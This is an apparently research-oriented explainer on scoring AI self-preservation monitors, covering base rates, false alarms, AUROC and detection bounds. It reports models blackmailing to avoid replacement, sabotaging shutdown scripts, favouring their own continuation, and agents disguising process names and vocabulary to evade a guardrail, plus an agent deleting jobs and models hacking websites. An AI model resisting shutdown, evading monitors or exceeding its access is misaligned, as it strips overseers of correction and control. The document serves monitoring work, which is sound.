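# Scoring Self-Preservation Monitors When Real Resistance Is Rare: Base Rates, False Alarms and Thresholds

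## What a self-preservation monitor is and how its errors are counted

A self-preservation monitor gives each run of an AI agent a suspicion score. A high score should indicate that the agent resisted being shut down, replaced or modified. An AI agent here means a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading their results. A trajectory is the complete record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results.

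Researchers mostly test such monitors on staged scenarios, written to give the agent both a reason and an opportunity to resist. They usually summarise the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen resisting run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In ordinary use, resistance may occur in fewer than one run in a million, so a monitor that does well on the staged test may be of little use there. Few people have published tests of monitors built specifically for self-preservation. The better-documented monitors detect related things, such as deception, conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, or requests for help with cyberattacks.

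### A staged replacement and its labels

In one scenario from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional firm. The firm's emails show that another AI system is about to replace Alex and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Alex can keep working or threaten to expose the officer. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a suite of such scenarios. The released model rarely uses blackmail in them.

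Each run is labelled positive if the agent acted to prevent or delay its own shutdown, replacement or modification, and negative otherwise. At a positive rate of 22%, a thousand runs would give 220 positives and 780 negatives. A researcher who wants a balanced test set would keep all the positives and draw 220 negatives at random. The researcher chooses this even split, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, similarly cut each evaluation set down to half high-stakes and half low-stakes conversations. They also discarded the examples that their AI labeller, GPT-4o, had placed between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. This gives clean labels, but it also makes the test easier than live traffic, which includes ambiguous cases.

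Labels also depend on what counts as resisting. For *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 cases. Each case includes a role, a threat to the agent's existence and a choice between an ethical option that may lead to shutdown and a risky one that preserves the agent but harms society. They asked each model for a "superficial thought" to show to users and an "inner thought" to keep hidden. Gemini-2.5-Pro picked the risky option in 26.3% of its superficial thoughts and 56.4% of its inner ones, so labelling by inner thoughts instead of superficial ones more than doubles the number of positives. The model only stated its choices, so neither figure measures actions.

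Arguing against shutdown is another borderline case. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), an auditor model talks with the tested model for up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement or migration, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. One transcript scored 8 for clear advocacy, although it contained no refusal or deception. If resistance requires action, that transcript is a negative, but one that is hard to tell from a positive.

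A hard negative is a harmless run that resembles resistance, such as one in which an engineer asks an agent to debug a shutdown script. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) included hard negatives in the test of their cyber-misuse monitor at Google DeepMind, because attack requests look much like ordinary defensive security work. Without hard negatives, a monitor can score well by reacting to vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues found that their monitor rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so once they deleted the word "emergency".

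### How a run gets its score

**Activation probes.** As a language model processes text it computes, at each of its layers, a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives one value per token, and then pools those values into a single score for the run. With mean pooling the formula is:

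score = σ( b + (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ )

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, often by logistic regression.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 tokens of honest work and another 20 that disable the script that would stop it. Mean pooling gives those 20 tokens about 0.2% of the weight in the average. Maximum pooling takes the highest single token value, so the honest tokens don't dilute the incident. However, a stray high value can also set the score, and long runs contain more of those. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, using a second, learned list of weights to set how much each token contributes.

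McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the plain mean, attention pooling and a close variant of attention pooling, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so they replaced it with a maximum. A sabotaged shutdown script is a short passage in a long run, so there is some reason to expect the maximum to work better for detecting self-preservation, though neither group tested this.

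**Persona vectors.** A persona vector is a direction in activation space that researchers associate with a trait. They can build one without a single example of real resistance, by prompting a model to answer questions with the trait and then without it, and subtracting:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The score of a run is the projection of its activations onto v, which is again a weighted sum. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to build such a vector for altruism. A second model rates every answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the average includes a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50. For a "survival-instinct" direction, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has the model answer questions about deactivation as someone who values their continued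 existence, and compares this with a non-matching instruction. Lu and colleagues built a self-preservation vector and found that it correlated positively with risky choices in their benchmark. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a practical advantage of the projection, which is available once the model has processed the prompt and before it has written anything.

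The subtraction can work with very little data. Anthropic tried it on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and one with "yes", and subtracted the final-token activations of one from those of the other. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction identified the prompts that would set off the misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic warned that the training that planted the trigger may have made the difference easy to find.

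A monitor can also be a **transcript reader**, a language model that scores the trajectory without access to activations. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the reader is prompted for a number from 0 to 100, where 50 means it has no idea, and is discouraged from giving round numbers. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) applies a reader to self-preservation. A judge model scores each run from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as the behaviour being present. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, but that check used 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours, so only a few can have concerned self-preservation. When GPT-5 scored the same transcripts five times, its scores varied a good deal, particularly on self-preservation. A run near the threshold might therefore be counted as self-preservation on one reading and not on the next.

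Probes need far less compute than readers because the monitored model has already computed the activations; McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at about six orders of magnitude. Activations may also carry information that the text lacks. Anthropic researchers derived a "desperate" direction from short stories about desperate characters and tracked it in Claude's activations. Strengthening it made Claude cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while the written reasoning stayed calm.

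But the same direction also became active when the model read the officer's pleading emails and when it was running out of tokens in a coding session, neither of which is resistance. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested emotion directions on another model, Gemma-3-27B, in a blackmail scenario. The projections plausibly described the scene but did not reliably predict what the model did next.

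The label behind the score records behaviour, so a high score does not show that the model wants to survive. An agent may interfere with a shutdown only because the shutdown would leave its task unfinished. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP. It treats KEEP as shutdown avoidance within the test, and explicitly not as proof of an objective, motive or intention.

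*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses "self" for the agent's role in a given context, without implying consciousness. In its experiment, a model compares a deployed system with a better-performing candidate, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. If the verdict changes with the role, the benchmark figures cannot be the reason, since they are the same both times, but other explanations remain possible. The wider evidence remains thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) and rated self-preservation in current models only "weakly plausible".

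### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

The monitor flags a run when the run's score is above a threshold that somebody has set. A flagged run is a true positive if the agent resisted and a false positive if it did not. An unflagged run is a false negative if the agent resisted and a true negative if it did not.

The table shows an invented test with 100 resisting and 100 harmless runs, and a monitor that gives only five different scores. Each row also shows what happens when the threshold is just below that row's score, so that the monitor flags the runs in that row and in every row above it.

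| Score | Resisting runs | Harmless runs | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 2 | 80 | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| 70 | 25 | 8 | 60 | 75% | 10% | 88% |
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 30 | 7 | 30 | 20 | 97% | 60% | 62% |
| 10 | 3 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With a threshold of 60, the monitor flags 85 runs, of which 75 are true positives and 10 are false positives. It misses 25 resisting runs and correctly passes 90 harmless ones. The true-positive rate (TPR), or catch rate, is the share of resisting runs that the monitor flags, here 75 of 100. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 10 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain resistance, here 75 of 85, or 88%.

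The base rate is the share of monitored runs that contain resistance, which is 50% in this test. Changing the base rate affects precision, which is calculated from both columns of the table, but not TPR or FPR, which each use only one. If 900 harmless runs with the same spread of scores were added, the same monitor would produce 100 false positives at a threshold of 60 instead of 10. The true positives would stay at 75, so precision would drop to 43%.

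Lowering the threshold catches more resistance but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots this tradeoff, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. For the invented monitor, TPR is 50% at an FPR of 2% and 75% at an FPR of 10%, and the curve ends where both reach 100%. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen resisting run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The 200 runs form 10,000 pairs of one resisting and one harmless run. The resisting run scores higher in 8,480 pairs and ties in 930, which gives a total of 8,945 and an AUROC of 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

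AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing monitors whose scores are on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose it for that reason in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and raw mean-difference projections do not. However, AUROC also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags 60% of harmless runs.

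### Review, blocking and measurement

How many errors are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the finished run to a reviewer, a false positive takes some of the reviewer's time, while a resisting run that scores below the threshold may never be noticed. A fairly low threshold therefore makes sense, as long as the reviewers can keep up. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could serve as a first filter even at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, if a more thorough analysis follows and the false alarms do not reach users.

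False positives matter more when a monitor blocks actions, because each one interrupts legitimate work. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed the probes that screen requests to Gemini, chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Blocking also requires a score before the action happens, so a monitor that needs the finished transcript can't do it. The evidence for early scores is not encouraging so far. The best probe of future behaviour that Fomin and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

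A monitor can also measure how often a behaviour occurs. In Bloom, for example, the result is the share of runs that score 7 or more. A single error matters little for this use, and false positives and false negatives partly cancel out, but only when the behaviour is common. At a threshold of 60, the monitor in the table would report resistance in 10% of runs from an agent that never resisted.

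## Estimating how rare real resistance is

Published rates of self-preserving behaviour reach 97% in staged tests. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its coding agents in ordinary use and reported no evidence of self-preservation as a motive. These findings are compatible because the tests give agents a reason to resist, which most agents at work probably never get. The base rate has to come from ordinary use, where the main difficulty is estimating how many cases monitoring could have missed.

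### Rates in staged tests

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note that their 2025 study included scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that the study put sixteen models in simulated workplaces where they faced imminent shutdown and had access to compromising information about the engineer responsible. When the scenario also ruled out ethical ways of preventing the shutdown, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

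Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested behaviour closer to sabotage. By Mao's account, it ran more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models had a task to complete and the means to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, subverted the mechanism to finish the task. The highest rate of interference in the study was 97%, under instructions that explicitly forbade it.

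In the role-reversal test from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, a model recommends whether to replace a deployed system with a better-performing candidate, once when told it is the deployed system and once when told it is the candidate. The test involves no sabotage. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios, each with scores on three to five standard benchmarks, and the candidate's average lead is at most 5 percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favours whichever system it has been told it is. Scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system both times don't add to the rate, since it may think the improvement is too small to justify a switch.

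Across 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4, and 13 models were above 40%. The rate fell as the candidate's lead grew, so the same models would have had lower rates if more scenarios had large leads. In roughly half of the scenarios the lead was under 2 points, which leaves room to argue either way. Models in the deployed role often brought up switching costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

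### Why staged rates are not base rates

An agent can only resist if something threatens it and it has some way to respond. The base rate is therefore a product of two factors:

base rate = (share of runs with an opportunity to resist) × (share of those runs in which the agent resists)

In a staged scenario, every run presents the agent with a shutdown it could obstruct. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one ordinary run in 10,000 does so, and that the agent obstructs 1% of those shutdowns. The base rate is then 1 in a million. If the agent obstructed 97% of them, as in Palisade's worst condition, the base rate would still be about 1 in 10,000.

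The second factor doesn't carry over well either, because researchers choose scenarios that are likely to elicit the behaviour. The 96% figure comes from a scenario in which the researchers gave the model blackmail material and removed its options for raising an objection. An ordinary email assistant that learns it will be replaced can usually object to somebody, and it is unlikely to have blackmail material.

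Instructions can also be ambiguous. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* cites a criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who argued that reported shutdown resistance may come from conflicting instructions rather than a goal of survival. An agent told to finish a task and to accept a shutdown halfway through can't do both. The criticism is weaker when the instructions explicitly forbid interfering with the shutdown, although the agent is still told to finish the task. An agent that disables a shutdown script out of confusion still counts as a positive, but the test doesn't show how often real operators write such conflicting instructions.

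The role-reversal rates are even worse estimates of a base rate. The models only made recommendations, so none of those runs would count as resistance if the label requires an action. A model may also argue for the deployed system because the prompt gave it that role, much as a debater argues for an assigned side.

Staging can also bias a rate downwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises that it is being tested. The model doesn't always mention this in its reasoning. If it accepts a staged shutdown because it recognises the test, the result will understate its resistance to a real shutdown.

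Uuk and colleagues had three raters judge whether each study in their review measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real deployment. No study got a high rating for generalising, which is partly why they judged self-preservation only "weakly plausible". They stress that this phrase describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability, so it can't be used as a base rate or as a reason to treat the risk as negligible. Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, and they chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking positive results. They add that researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly, which makes monitoring ordinary use more important.

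### What monitoring of real use has found

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of motives, such as self-preservation, beyond the original task.

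This doesn't show that there were zero cases of resistance in tens of millions of runs, because OpenAI was describing motives, whereas a positive here is an action. Its agents were sometimes overly eager to get around restrictions to do what the user had asked. An agent that cancels a shutdown timer to finish a job would be a positive here, but OpenAI could reasonably treat it as a moderate case of this overeagerness. The published figures don't show whether any of the 1,000 moderate alerts were of this kind.

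The monitor's catch rate is also unknown. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees can only report what they notice, so their reports probably overrepresent obvious cases.

Incidents can escape monitoring altogether, as one did at Anthropic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the company's risk report of August 2026, describes an employee whose AI use was unmonitored and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and deleted a number of other jobs. People noticed the deletions and shut it down. The deletion seems to have been an accident, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent was protecting itself,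 so this run would be a negative. It would make a good hard negative because a resisting agent might also end other processes.

A more awkward case comes from an account, apparently Anthropic's own, of many independent Mythos 5 agents sharing resources in a slightly faulty setup. The agents killed one another's processes and tried to keep their own from being killed. Some gave new processes disguised names, and some launched decoys. Others wrongly assumed that a guardrail was killing them for using certain keywords in their reasoning, so they decided to disguise their vocabulary.

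Killing another agent's process is not in itself resistance, because it shuts down a different agent. An agent that disguises its own process to keep it running is acting to prevent its own shutdown, which counts as a positive under the definition used here, even if the shutdown wouldn't come from a human. Someone who only cares about defiance of human operators might exclude agents that were hiding from other agents, but would probably keep those that thought they were evading a guardrail. Whoever estimates a base rate has to decide which of these runs to include before counting, because one faulty setup can produce many of them at once.

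One case has a usable denominator, though it concerns hacking and not self-preservation. thezvi reports that in Anthropic's evaluations the AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found these incidents only in a later review, after similar events at OpenAI. If each incident corresponds to one run, the rate is about 1 in 47,000. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic says they never deviated from trying to solve them, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary office or coding work. But it shows that serious misbehaviour can be rarer than 1 in 10,000 and still turn up in one company's testing.

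### The bound from zero observed cases

Suppose that a perfect monitor watches n runs and reviewers confirm no resistance in any of them. If resistance occurs independently in a share p of runs, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to e^(−np). To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing, set the probability to 0.05:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

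If no real resistance appears in 10 million runs, the upper bound on its rate is 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

Real monitors miss cases. If the monitor catches a share of resisting runs equal to its TPR, the probability that a run both contains resistance and gets flagged is p × TPR. Putting this in place of p gives:

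p < 3 / (n × TPR)

With 10 million runs and a TPR of 50%, the bound is 6 in 10 million. The table shows how the bound changes with the number of runs and the TPR.

| Runs monitored, no confirmed case | TPR 100% | TPR 50% | TPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 6 in 1 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 6 in 10 million | 3 in 1 million |
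| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million |

The TPR here has to cover every step from the run to the final verdict. If the monitor flags 80% of resisting runs but a later filter or reviewer dismisses half of those, the TPR is 40%. It also has to be the TPR for real resistance, but researchers can usually measure TPR only on staged cases. If an agent that really wanted to avoid shutdown would be more discreet than one in a blackmail scenario, the TPR could be 10% instead of 50%, and the bound would be five times higher.

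Only runs that the monitor actually read count towards n. Anthropic samples some kinds of traffic, and thezvi quotes one share as 0.2%, for certain internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. At that share, 10 million runs contribute 20,000 to n, and finding no resistance in them gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700, even with a perfect monitor. Sampling also has to be random with respect to the behaviour. If the unmonitored runs are the ones with the most sensitive access, as with the deleted jobs, the bound does not apply to them.

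The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that runs are independent. The Mythos 5 agents that hid their processes did so in one faulty setup, and thousands of runs in a sound setup might never have revealed the problem. Suppose that 10 million runs come from 2,000 deployments, each with its own instructions and tools, and that resistance depends entirely on the deployment. Then there are only 2,000 independent observations. If the monitor would have caught resistance in any deployment that had the problem, finding zero cases would show only that fewer than 3 in 2,000 deployments, or 0.15%, have it. The next deployment could be one of those, and its agents might resist often.

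The same formula works if reviewers do confirm real cases, but the 3 becomes about 4.7 after one case and 6.3 after two. For example, one confirmed case in 10 million runs at a TPR of 50% gives a best estimate of 2 in 10 million and an upper bound of about 9 in 10 million.

For OpenAI's coding agents, "tens of millions" means n is at least 10 million. If reviewers had checked every alert against the definition of resistance and found no real case, and the TPR were known to be 50%, then 6 in 10 million would be a fair upper bound for internal coding work of that period. None of these conditions is known to hold, so the figure is only an illustration. It doesn't apply to customer-service agents, or to agents that manage the deployment of other AI systems and so regularly encounter shutdowns and replacements.

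### Correcting the flag rate for false alarms

The bound depends on people reviewing the flags. It would be cheaper to estimate the base rate from the number of flags alone, and epidemiologists have a standard formula for doing so with imperfect diagnostic tests, the Rogan-Gladen correction. Flags come from resisting runs that the monitor catches and from harmless runs that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

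Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This works well for common behaviours. At a threshold of 60, the invented monitor from the previous section has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 10%. If it flags 23% of runs in a new staged test, the estimated rate of resistance is (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or 20%. An error of one percentage point in the FPR would change this estimate by only about 1.2 points.

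Now suppose the true base rate is 1 in a million and a much stricter monitor has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1%. Over 10 million runs, 10 contain resistance and the monitor catches 5 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless runs. The flag rate is 0.10005%, and resistance affects only the last digit.

To use the correction, somebody has to know the FPR. Suppose they tested the monitor on 100,000 harmless runs and it flagged 100. The estimate is then 0.1%, but chance alone makes anything from roughly 0.08% to 0.12% plausible. Here is what the correction gives across that interval:

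| Assumed FPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 4 in 10,000 |
| 0.10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.12% | about −4 in 10,000 |

The first estimate is 400 times too high and the last is impossible. The middle one is right only because it assumes exactly the right FPR. An error in the FPR shifts the estimate by roughly that error divided by the TPR, so the correction is useless unless the uncertainty in the FPR is well below base rate × TPR. In this example that product is 5 in 10 million. Reducing the uncertainty even to that level would take a test on about 15 billion harmless runs.

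Even if the FPR were known exactly, the number of false alarms in 10 million runs would still vary by chance, typically by about 100 in either direction, which is far more than the 5 true positives. Measuring the FPR is also circular, because the only practical source of so many harmless runs is ordinary traffic, which people would have to assume contains no resistance. Any resistance it did contain would count as false alarms, so the correction would subtract the resistance it was supposed to measure.

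Reviewing the flags avoids the problem, because reviewers remove the false alarms from the count and the estimate no longer depends on the FPR. The estimate is then the number of confirmed cases divided by n × TPR. In the example, 5 confirmed cases among 10 million runs at a TPR of 50% give the correct rate of 1 in a million, but reviewers have to read 10,005 flagged runs.

### Choosing a range of base rates

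The evidence doesn't support a single base rate, so it is reasonable to judge a monitor at several between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The last column of the table uses the formula for zero observed cases to show how many runs it would take to rule out a higher rate.

| Base rate | Resisting runs in 10 million | Runs with no confirmed case needed to rule out a higher rate (TPR 50%) |
|---|---|---|
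| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 60 million |

The top of the range, 1 in 10,000, is pessimistic for current coding agents. Even if all of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts had been resistance, they would amount to at most about 1 in 10,000 trajectories, and many of them were staff tests. The true rate could only be higher if the monitor missed a large share of cases. But 1 in 10,000 might be too low for an agent that often faces shutdown. The bottom of the range, one resisting run in 10 million, is consistent with everything OpenAI has reported. A lower rate would also be consistent, but supporting it would take well over 60 million clean runs.

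Which end of the base-rate range matters more depends on the decision. The low end is the harder test of whether reviewers will find any real resistance among the false alarms, because precision falls as the base rate falls. The high end is the safer assumption when estimating how many resisting runs the monitor will miss. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor with a TPR of 50% misses 500 of the 1,000 resisting runs in every 10 million runs.

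A new model can change the rate of real resistance because it may resist more or less often when it has the opportunity. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* reports a self-preservation rate of 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat and 61.3% for the next version, GPT-5.2-Chat. A change of settings may be enough. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 41.6% to 85.6% when the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning. These figures measure what models recommended in staged scenarios, so the real rate may not change by the same factor or even in the same direction. Still, they make it unwise to assume that a new version will behave like the last one.

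A new kind of task changes how often a model has the opportunity to resist, and this shift could be much larger. An agent that fixes bugs may almost never encounter its own shutdown, while one that manages a computing cluster or upgrades systems from one AI model to another may encounter it every day. If opportunities go from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the base rate rises a hundredfold without any change in the model.

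After either kind of change, the old system's clean record no longer bounds the new system's rate, so n restarts at zero. With a TPR of 50%, an operator then needs 60,000 monitored runs without a confirmed case to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, and 6 million to rule out a rate above 1 in a million.

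## Converting AUROC into expected alerts

An operator who knows a monitor's TPR and FPR and assumes a base rate can work out how many alerts to expect and how many of them will be real. AUROC alone isn't enough for this, because monitors with the same AUROC can have very different TPRs at the thresholds that keep false alarms manageable.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write π for the base rate, T for the TPR and F for the FPR. The monitor correctly flags a share πT of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F. Precision is therefore:

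precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. It is often easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × T / F

The left side is the odds that a flagged run contains resistance. On the right, π / (1 − π) is the odds before seeing the score, and T / F is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a resisting run than a harmless one. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the FPR must be no higher than about the base rate, because T can't exceed 1.

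*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a computer security paper, is the classic statement of the problem. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The odds of having the disease are 1 to 9,999 before the test, and a positive result multiplies them by 99, which makes them 1 to 101.

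Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every one of those records would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that FPR, a detector that caught only 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. If the detector caught them all but its FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit such a detector more than its ability to recognise intrusions. In the published tests he reviews, several detectors had FPRs between 10 and 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to what he required.

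He also pointed out that the results depend on the unit of counting, and the same is true when monitoring agents. Suppose a monitor scores every tool call separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If a trajectory has 50 calls and the errors are independent, the monitor will flag about 40% of harmless trajectories at least once. If π in the formula is a share of trajectories, F must also be a rate per trajectory.

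### A million runs a week

Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 trajectories a week and assumes that 1 in 100,000 contains resistance, a base rate within the range suggested in the previous section. The operator would then expect ten trajectories with resistance a week. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 on a balanced staged test.

To get from AUROC to a TPR and an FPR, one has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that the scores of harmless and resisting runs both follow normal curves with the same spread. Put the harmless scores at mean 0 with standard deviation 1, and the resisting scores at mean d. The difference between a random resisting score and a random harmless one is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

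AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d / √2 = 1.645, so d = 2.33. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs is also 2.33, because Φ(2.33) = 0.99. The threshold therefore equals the average score of resisting runs, so the monitor catches half of them. The table compares this threshold on a balanced test and in a week of use.

| | Balanced test | One week of use |
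|---|---|---|
| Resisting runs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 999,990 |
| True positives | 500 | 5 |
| False positives | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 98% | 0.05% |

In both columns, the monitor flags resisting runs 50 times as often as harmless ones. An alert therefore raises even odds of resistance to 50 to 1, and odds of 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 2,000. In the second case, reviewers would read about 2,000 false alarms for each real case, though someone who knew only the balanced test might expect nearly every alert to be real.

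That ratio is inversely proportional to the base rate. It would be 200 false alarms per catch at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 200,000 at 1 in 10 million, where a real case would occur only about once every ten weeks.

### Three monitors with the same AUROC

The TPR of 50% came from the assumption of equal spread, which there is no particular reason to believe. Let the resisting scores have mean μ and a spread s times that of the harmless scores. The formulas become:

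AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²))

TPR = Φ((μ − z) / s)

Here z is the threshold, which is 2.326 for an FPR of 1%. To keep AUROC at 0.95, μ has to equal 1.645 × √(1 + s²). These are the results for three monitors:

| Spread of resisting scores (s) | Mean of resisting scores (μ) | (μ − z) / s | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.678 | 0.676 | 75% |
| 1 | 2.326 | 0.000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.839 | −0.975 | 16% |

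All three monitors have an AUROC of 0.95, but the best catches more than four times as many resisting runs as the worst. The gap widens at stricter thresholds. The next table shows how many of the ten weekly cases each monitor would catch on average.

| FPR | False alarms a week | Caught, s = 2 | Caught, s = 1 | Caught, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
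| 1% | 10,000 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.001 |

The monitor with the narrow spread is the best of the three at an FPR of 20% but nearly useless at 0.1%. It gives every resisting run a moderately high score, but hardly any score as high as the highest-scoring harmless runs. When the spread is wide, some resisting runs score no higher than ordinary harmless runs, while others score far above almost all harmless runs. The low-scoring resisting runs reduce AUROC, but a monitor with a strict threshold would miss them even if their scores were moderately high.

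The spread s might well be narrow in a staged test that repeats one scenario and wide in one that mixes subtle and blatant cases. If so, s partly reflects the test's design, and the spread for real resistance could differ from both.

The same problem occurs with score distributions that aren't normal. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.8. In the first, the negatives' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the positives' scores were bunched near the top. In the second, the positives' scores were spread evenly and the negatives' scores were bunched near the bottom. These distributions imply that at an FPR of 1%, the first classifier catches only 4% of positives, while the second catches 32%.

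Real monitors can also rank differently by AUROC than at a fixed FPR. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on high-stakes conversations, their probes had a higher average AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model prompted to do the same job, but the prompted model caught more at an FPR of 1%. Someone choosing a monitor by AUROC would have picked the probe, even if they planned to run it at a 1% FPR.

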